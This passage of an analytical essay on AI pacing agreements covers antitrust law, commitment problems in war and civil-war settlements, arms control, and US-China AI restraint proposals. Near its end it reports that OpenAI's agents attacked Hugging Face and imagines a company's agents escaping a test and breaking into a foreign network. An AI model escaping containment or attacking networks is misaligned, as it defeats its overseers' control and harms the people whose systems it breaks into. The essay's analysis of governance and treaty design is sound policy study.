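Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials think.

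On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*). The suit shows that public calls for coordination can bring legal costs before anyone has agreed to anything, though it doesn't show that any pact existed.

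### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations between companies. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think companies needed one to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because they could use the two together to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the waiver request a ruse.

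Part of this dispute comes from confusing the sharing of technical warnings with agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Competitors can already share technical warnings fairly safely. In 2014 federal enforcers said in a statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate pace or timing. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case about safety talks than about a joint delay.

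Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance. Either would help, but a promise not to prosecute doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and a later administration could withdraw it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, that protection is only partial for pacing. The Act is about companies doing research together, so it is an awkward fit for companies that agree to do less research.

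A statute that requires each developer to wait solves most of the antitrust problem, because developers that obey the law aren't conspiring, even if they all stop on the same day. A statutory rule is also harder to roll back than a voluntary one, because no developer can leave it, and it covers companies that would never have signed an agreement.

Informal government approval gives companies much weaker protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity just because federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices and tacitly approved it. The voluntary White House accord therefore probably wouldn't protect its signatories if they also agreed on a delay. A state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law, but only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises the companies.

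The federal Defense Production Act already offers one model for a supervised agreement. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow production would be new, and a court might not accept it.

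If Congress wrote an exemption, it could reduce Ferguson's worry by keeping it narrow. The exemption might cover only delays that an outside evaluator had found necessary, require an official to attend the meetings, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, give new developers the right to join, and expire after two years. Developers might want it to last longer, but a permanent exemption could protect a cartel long after the danger had passed.

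### Whether the race is a coordination problem

In the cases discussed so far, every firm prefers mutual restraint to mutual neglect. But Karnofsky expects competitors to keep going if Anthropic pauses, and he writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

His doubt makes sense if some developers would rather race than slow down together. They may think the danger is small, or they may be behind and hope to catch up. Suppose that for one such firm mutual racing is worth 3 and mutual restraint only 1, while T stays at 5. The condition for lasting restraint then becomes d ≥ (5 − 1) / (5 − 3) = 2. Because d can't exceed 1, this firm would race however patient it was and however well restraint was verified.

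The other view is that competition keeps developers from being as cautious as they would like. Amanda Askell and colleagues argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may each cut corners even though all would be better off cooperating. The leaders' statements in 2026 fit this view, as does the fact that no company paused after the Future of Life Institute's open letter in 2023. But a firm that simply wanted to race would not have paused either, so the lack of a pause doesn't show which explanation is right.

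Whether developers would support a binding rule may depend on how much restraint it demands. Amodei supports a slower pace but calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He might therefore see a waiting period as a coordination problem but oppose a ban outright. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Its supporters can't expect developers to agree to such a ban among themselves, so they would need an enforcer that doesn't depend on the developers' consent.

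A drafter can learn something about developers' preferences by offering them a pledge that binds only if every named rival signs. A developer that prefers mutual restraint risks little by signing, as long as the pledge includes good inspections and the government has cleared it under competition law. A developer that still refuses may well prefer to race, and a better agreement is unlikely to change its mind.

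## Rules that bind parties to a conflict

A regulator can fine a developer that never agreed to a rule, but hostile governments and rebel armies rarely have anyone above them with that power. So each side has to judge whether the other will keep an agreement, and whether it would itself survive if the other broke it.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. If they agree on who would probably win, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fight anyway. They may bluff about their strength or resolve, so neither can believe what the other says. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from an agreement but can't trust each other to keep it later.

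Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute territory worth 100. The declining state would win a war 70% of the time today but only 40% of the time in five years, and fighting costs each side 10. If the declining state fights now, it expects 70 − 10 = 60. In five years the rising state will expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it won't accept less than 50 in a settlement. The declining state would then get at most 50, and may get only the 30 it would expect from fighting at that point.

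Both would be better off with a permanent settlement that gave the declining state 65. The rising state would keep 35, which is more than the 20 it expects from a war today. But the declining state knows that the rising state can demand new terms once it is stronger. Fearon points out that war can follow even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. The declining state doesn't even have to fear an attack, because the peace it would later have to accept is reason enough to fight now.

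An outside power could solve the problem by guaranteeing the 65. Otherwise the rising state can compensate the declining state in advance. A payment of slightly more than 30 would bring the declining state's total above 60 even if it later got only 30, and would leave the rising state with nearly 40. Similarly, when one European power gained territory, its rivals were sometimes allowed to gain some too as compensation.

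Compensation works only if the rising state has enough to hand over before the balance shifts. Fearon's formal model divides the stakes into rounds. Let d be the value of the next round compared with this one, p₁ and p₂ the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c the declining state's cost of fighting, where one round's stakes equal 1. Even if the rising state offers everything in the first round, the declining state does better by attacking when

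d × p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

If d is 0.5, the first round accounts for 50 of the 100 units of total value. The declining state would get all 50 and then 30% of the remaining 50, for a total of 65, so it has no reason to fight. If d is 0.9, the first round accounts for only 10 units, and the same offer is worth 10 + 27 = 37. Patience makes war more likely here because most of the value comes after the shift, whereas it helps competing firms restrain themselves.

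Fearon doubts that fear of decline often causes a war by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

### When one breach can be fatal

Firms can deter each other from breaking an agreement by threatening to retaliate in the next round. Fearon uses two gunslingers to show when this fails. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, the prospect of many peaceful years doesn't protect either of them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

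A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, even if it won. If whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, each state needs at least 60 to refrain from attacking. Together they need 120, so no settlement is possible. If the attacker wins 55% of the time, each needs only 45 and they can settle. Fearon suspects that first-strike advantages seldom rule out every settlement, though they narrow the range of possible ones.

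Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks share the same basic mechanism. A drafter can therefore check any agreement between enemies for a step that would quickly make one of them much stronger.

### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Settling a civil war nearly always involves such a step, because the two sides have to merge or disband their armies. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. Yet the two sides held formal talks in 17 of the 41 wars, and almost all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter concludes that enemies can often agree on terms but are afraid to carry them out.

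| Guarantee from an outside power | Wars with formal talks | Successful settlements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 |
| A public promise to intervene | 1 | 1 |
| At least 500 soldiers | 3 | 3 |
| At least 10,000 soldiers | 2 | 2 |

Walter used cross-tabulations to compare guarantees with other explanations, such as the war's length and death toll, a military stalemate, ethnic or religious divisions, and mediation. Guarantees predicted success best. She also tried a regression, but left out the details because the method worked poorly when no guaranteed settlement had failed. The pattern is unlikely to be luck. If guarantees had made no difference, the chance that all six wars with guarantees would be among the eight successes is about 0.2% (28 of the 12,376 ways to pick six wars from 17).

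Walter's coding somewhat favours this result. She counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so the two cases in the last row, both in Lebanon, could hardly have failed. Without them the chance rises to about 1.1%, which is still low. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold, which would make guarantees seem more effective than they are.

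The two settlements that succeeded without a guarantee, in Colombia and Yemen, fit Walter's theory fairly well. Neither side in those wars had a loyal army to disband. The fighters were mostly armed peasants or tribes, and the two sides could buy the loyalty of the generals or tribal leaders who mattered.

Guarantees and political terms partly substituted for each other. In Sudan, the rebels' security guarantee was little more than a personal promise from Haile Selassie, the emperor of neighbouring Ethiopia, but the 1972 settlement gave the South its own regional government and revenue, and half the posts in the army's southern command. Lebanon's limited political agreements relied on thousands of foreign troops. Walter later argued in *Committing to Peace* (2001) that the two sides need both security guarantees while they disarm and guaranteed shares of power in the first government afterwards.

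Some of the settlements this study counts as successful did not last. The Ethiopian army overthrew Haile Selassie in 1974, so he could no longer provide the protection he had promised. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the South's regional government, and the civil war resumed. Lebanon's war also resumed and lasted until 1990. A guarantee may protect enemies while they disarm, but the drafter also has to consider how long the guarantor will be able and willing to help.

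### Ceasefires between states

States keep their armies after a war, so they can take a risk on peace more safely. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied which terms help a ceasefire last, using hazard analysis of international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. This method estimates the risk that fighting resumes in each period, given that peace has lasted until then, which is much like the yearly risk that a law is rolled back.

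Stronger agreements went with longer peace even after she controlled for how decisive the victory was, how damaging the war had been, how strong each side was and other factors. The helpful terms included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes.

*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) explains why such terms might matter even though peacekeepers have few weapons. Each side keeps a ceasefire because it expects the other to retaliate after a breach. This works only if lasting peace is worth more to each side than a surprise attack, if each side can detect a breach in time, and if accidents don't start a cycle of retaliation. Peacekeepers help mainly with the last two. They investigate who fired first, and a government that doesn't want to retaliate but fears looking weak can complain to them instead. A government that accepts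 inspectors also gives some evidence that it isn't planning an attack.

The raw figures seem to contradict this. International personnel went to almost three-quarters of the pairs of states that had fought each other since the Second World War, and war was much more likely to resume where peacekeepers were present. But peacekeepers may be sent mostly to the conflicts that were already the most dangerous. The invented figures below show how that could hide a benefit of peacekeeping.

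| | Conflicts with peacekeepers | War resumes | Conflicts without peacekeepers | War resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard conflicts | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Easy conflicts | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All conflicts | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

In this example, peacekeepers reduce the risk in both kinds of conflict but seem to increase it overall. Suzanne Werner found that enforcement by third parties made renewed war more likely, but she warned that this might only be because third parties tended to step in when peace was most fragile. Fortna later found that peacekeeping significantly improved the chances of lasting peace once she took such differences between conflicts into account.

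Selection can also make strong agreements look more effective than they are. Two governments that have no wish to fight again may accept every term, while hard conflicts may produce weak agreements because neither side will accept inspectors. Researchers can control for how destructive a war was much more easily than for what leaders privately intended.

The same doubt applies to ceasefires in civil wars. PeaceRep's *PA-X Data featured in new analysis of ceasefire design and effectiveness* describes a study by Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher, who found that ceasefires lasted longer if they dealt with demobilisation and the issues behind the war. Parties may agree to such terms only when they are already close to peace.

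### Disarming in steps

Enemies who don't trust each other can start with steps that neither side would regret much. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood set out a method for this called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT).

1. One side announces a small concession and the date on which it will make it.
2. It makes the concession on time, in a form that the other side can check.
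3. It invites the other side to respond with a concession of its own choice, but goes ahead without waiting for a promise.
4. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself.
5. If the other side responds, it makes a larger concession.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned such tests. They had been negotiating a test ban for years, so Kennedy's announcement was probably only part of the reason they signed.

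Even a small step in disarmament is risky if it leaves a side unable to defend itself. Suppose two armies each give up a tenth of their original troops every month, and each needs 40% of its original troops to survive a surprise attack. Either army can safely make the first six cuts, but the seventh leaves it exposed. An army that planned to attack in the seventh month would also make the first six cuts, so making them is weak evidence of good faith. An opponent that foresees this may stop disarming early.

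Walter argues that enemies who have to disarm completely can postpone the step that leaves them exposed, or approach it gradually, but can't avoid it. Even a plan that is 95% safe may be unacceptable if the other 5% means annihilation. Protection during that step can help. In Zimbabwe in 1979, British and Commonwealth troops stayed at the points where rebel fighters assembled. The rebel leader Robert Mugabe, who had said two years earlier that he would rather control the army than parliament, called their presence "really vital".

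### How states leave arms control agreements

Giving up all their weapons would leave nuclear powers exposed, so they have mostly agreed only to limit them. These agreements have still ended, often because one side wanted a weapon that the agreement prohibited.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. The United States wanted to build such defences, so in December 2001 it gave the required six months' notice that it would withdraw. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

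The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. From 2014 the US government accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 the United States withdrew, again after six months' notice. China had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so it expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready.

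Six months' notice gives the other side some time to prepare, but by Amodei's estimate, six months could be as long as the whole American lead over China in AI. Notice also does little good if a party secretly prepares or stops admitting inspectors before giving it.

A drafter can instead make the benefits of an agreement reversible. When Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions subject to a "snapback" clause. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies on the Council couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran.

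Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, about three weeks before the clause would have expired. The clause worked as written, but Iran, Russia and China called the result invalid, and Iran didn't go back to the agreed limits. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most Council members said it no longer had the right. A snapback clause should therefore specify whether a party that has left can still use it.

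Snapback suits benefits that the enforcing states still control. If a country broke an AI agreement, other states could stop selling it chips, but they couldn't recover chips already delivered or model weights already copied.

### Firms and adversaries compared

| | Competing firms | Parties to a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Regulators and courts can punish any firm that sells in their territory | Usually nobody, unless an outside power guarantees the terms |
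| Stake | Revenue and market share | Territory, control of the government or survival |
| Does the loser survive? | Usually its staff and investors can move on, and another firm may buy what is left | Perhaps not, so it may never get the chance to retaliate |
| Shifting strength | A firm that falls behind can raise money, license a model or merge | A state that falls behind can't sell itself to the leader, and may prefer to fight early |
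| Secrecy | Auditors can see trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement | Inspectors may learn which targets to attack |
| Entrants | A law can cover new firms automatically | Each new state has to consent or give in to pressure |
| Exit | A firm can drop a pledge at once, but can escape a law only by leaving the market | A state can usually leave after a few months' notice, or simply stop complying |

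Neutral monitors, small first steps and thresholds for entry into force can work in both settings because they help each party learn what the others are doing before it risks much. Fines and lawsuits work only where a court can enforce payment, so they don't transfer to rival states. Retaliation transfers only as long as the injured side would survive a breach.

Governments do have one advantage over firms. They can openly agree to slow down together, whereas competition law may forbid companies to do so.

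Firms could also set up a joint commission, like those in Fortna's study of ceasefires, to investigate suspected breaches before anyone retaliates. If one developer released a model early, for example, the others might mistake an innocent change of plan for a breach and relax their own safeguards.

Outside guarantors are the hardest device to transfer to an AI agreement between great powers. A guarantor must have an interest in keeping its promise and enough force to punish either side. Britain could punish either side in Zimbabwe, but no state could punish both the United States and China.

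### When governments treat AI firms as instruments of rivalry

Some firms belong in both columns of the table. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that the US Defense Department has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. They also cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. A foreign government may therefore see a company's new model as a military advance, even if the US government had no part in it.

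The company's own government then both enforces safety rules against the firm and benefits if the firm gets ahead of foreign rivals. In the earlier game between firms, the expected fine had to exceed 2 to deter a breach. If the government enforces a fine of 10 90% of the time, the expected fine is 9. If it enforces the fine only 20% of the time once a foreign rival seems close, the expected fine falls to 2 and no longer deters a breach. The rule would weaken without any change to its text, just when companies and governments were most tempted to hurry.

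Drafters can make the rule depend less on that government's current attitude. The rule could give the people it protects a right to sue, and it could limit any national security exemption to named systems for a limited time, instead of exempting a whole company. Starting with duties that a government would want during a rivalry, such as protecting model weights from theft, also helps. Rules that slow a release will be harder to keep, because officials will hear the race argument from defence colleagues as well as from companies.

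### A promise not to exploit a lead

The commitment problem could become severe if one country expected AI to give it overwhelming power. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that this creates a significant risk of war before any state builds such a system. Patell and Guest are less sure that AI could bring so large an advantage, but they point out that a rival might attack merely because it believed AI could. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is.

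Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce this risk through "restraint", which means trying to convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They argue that this would serve American interests because a preventive war would badly harm even the winner. The United States sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

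The promise faces two main difficulties, the first of which is the shift in power. A public pledge is normally credible because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but that damage may be trivial next to the gains from dominating a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the adversary might by then be too weak to. An aggressive government could therefore make the pledge and break it once it was strong enough.

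The other difficulty is that governments change. Even if a rival trusts the current president, it can't know who will hold office when the technology arrives, or how that person would behave with so much power. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, which shows that one president's commitments may do little to bind the next.

Patell and Guest reply that restraint may not have to be fully convincing. Suppose a rival government sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is 12.5%. If the rival would start a war at 10%, lowering only the last estimate to 35% cuts the risk to 8.75% and prevents the war. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows where a real government's threshold lies.

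The suggestions range from diplomacy to writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave. A specification is easy to write, but its owner can rewrite it quickly, so a worried rival would probably give it little weight. "Foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival, would be much more durable. The most effective versions may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

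### A staged agreement to stop

A more drastic approach is to prevent anyone from gaining the advantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Its proposal would work as follows:

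- The coalition prohibits training runs above 10^24 computing operations.
- It must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.
- Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, must keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Members also restrict research that would make AI more capable or help people evade the agreement.

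The prohibited level is a hundred times lower than the threshold in California's SB 53, and some published models already exceed it. The chip limit makes it hard to cheat on a small scale. Sixteen H100s, each running at half its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in about two weeks, so someone could do a smaller run without approval. Such runs will produce more capable models as training methods improve, which is why the proposal restricts research as well as computing.

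Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want other states to receive security and access to AI infrastructure if they join the halt, and to face economic sanctions if they refuse.

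If the agreement worked, it would directly address the commitment problem, because neither side would expect the other to become much stronger. But both would still own their chips. A government that left the agreement could restart training quickly, and the one with more chips would gain more. China has had far less AI computing infrastructure than the United States, so it would have more reason to fear that both sides might resume training.

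Scher and colleagues say the agreement could grow in stages. Counting chips would be a sensible early step, but even that could expose a country, since a list of its data centres would also help an attacker. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded small islands to protect Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war both had wanted to avoid.

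The paper acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt its plan, and that the plan would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. These drawbacks are easier to justify if the danger is as great as the paper claims. A government that thought the chance of extinction was tiny would have little reason to accept them.

### Agreements made after a crisis

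In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that states will agree on strong rules before something goes wrong. The US government can regulate its own companies without help from other countries, so it sees little to gain from a treaty. Inspections would require great powers to reveal what they most want to protect, and smaller countries have little leverage over them. Leicht also expects governments to keep changing their minds about what AI is for, so a treaty that starts with deepfakes or jobs may be out of date by the time negotiators reach military uses.

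He therefore expects narrow agreements after a shock. The naval powers similarly limited their fleets in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. He advises experts to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency meeting. But leaders in a hurry may write bad terms, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919.

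Developments since then fit his view fairly well. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States announced the agreement in September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The two governments planned another exchange by November but use different names for the talks, which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks and a reporting channel are far less than a limit on training, and either government can end them without breaking a treaty.

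The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly, though a government that had ordered such an attack would offer the same explanation. Peacekeepers can examine the site of a border clash and report to both sides. Similarly, an AI channel would be more useful if both governments agreed in advance which technical experts could inspect the agents' logs and how soon they would get access.
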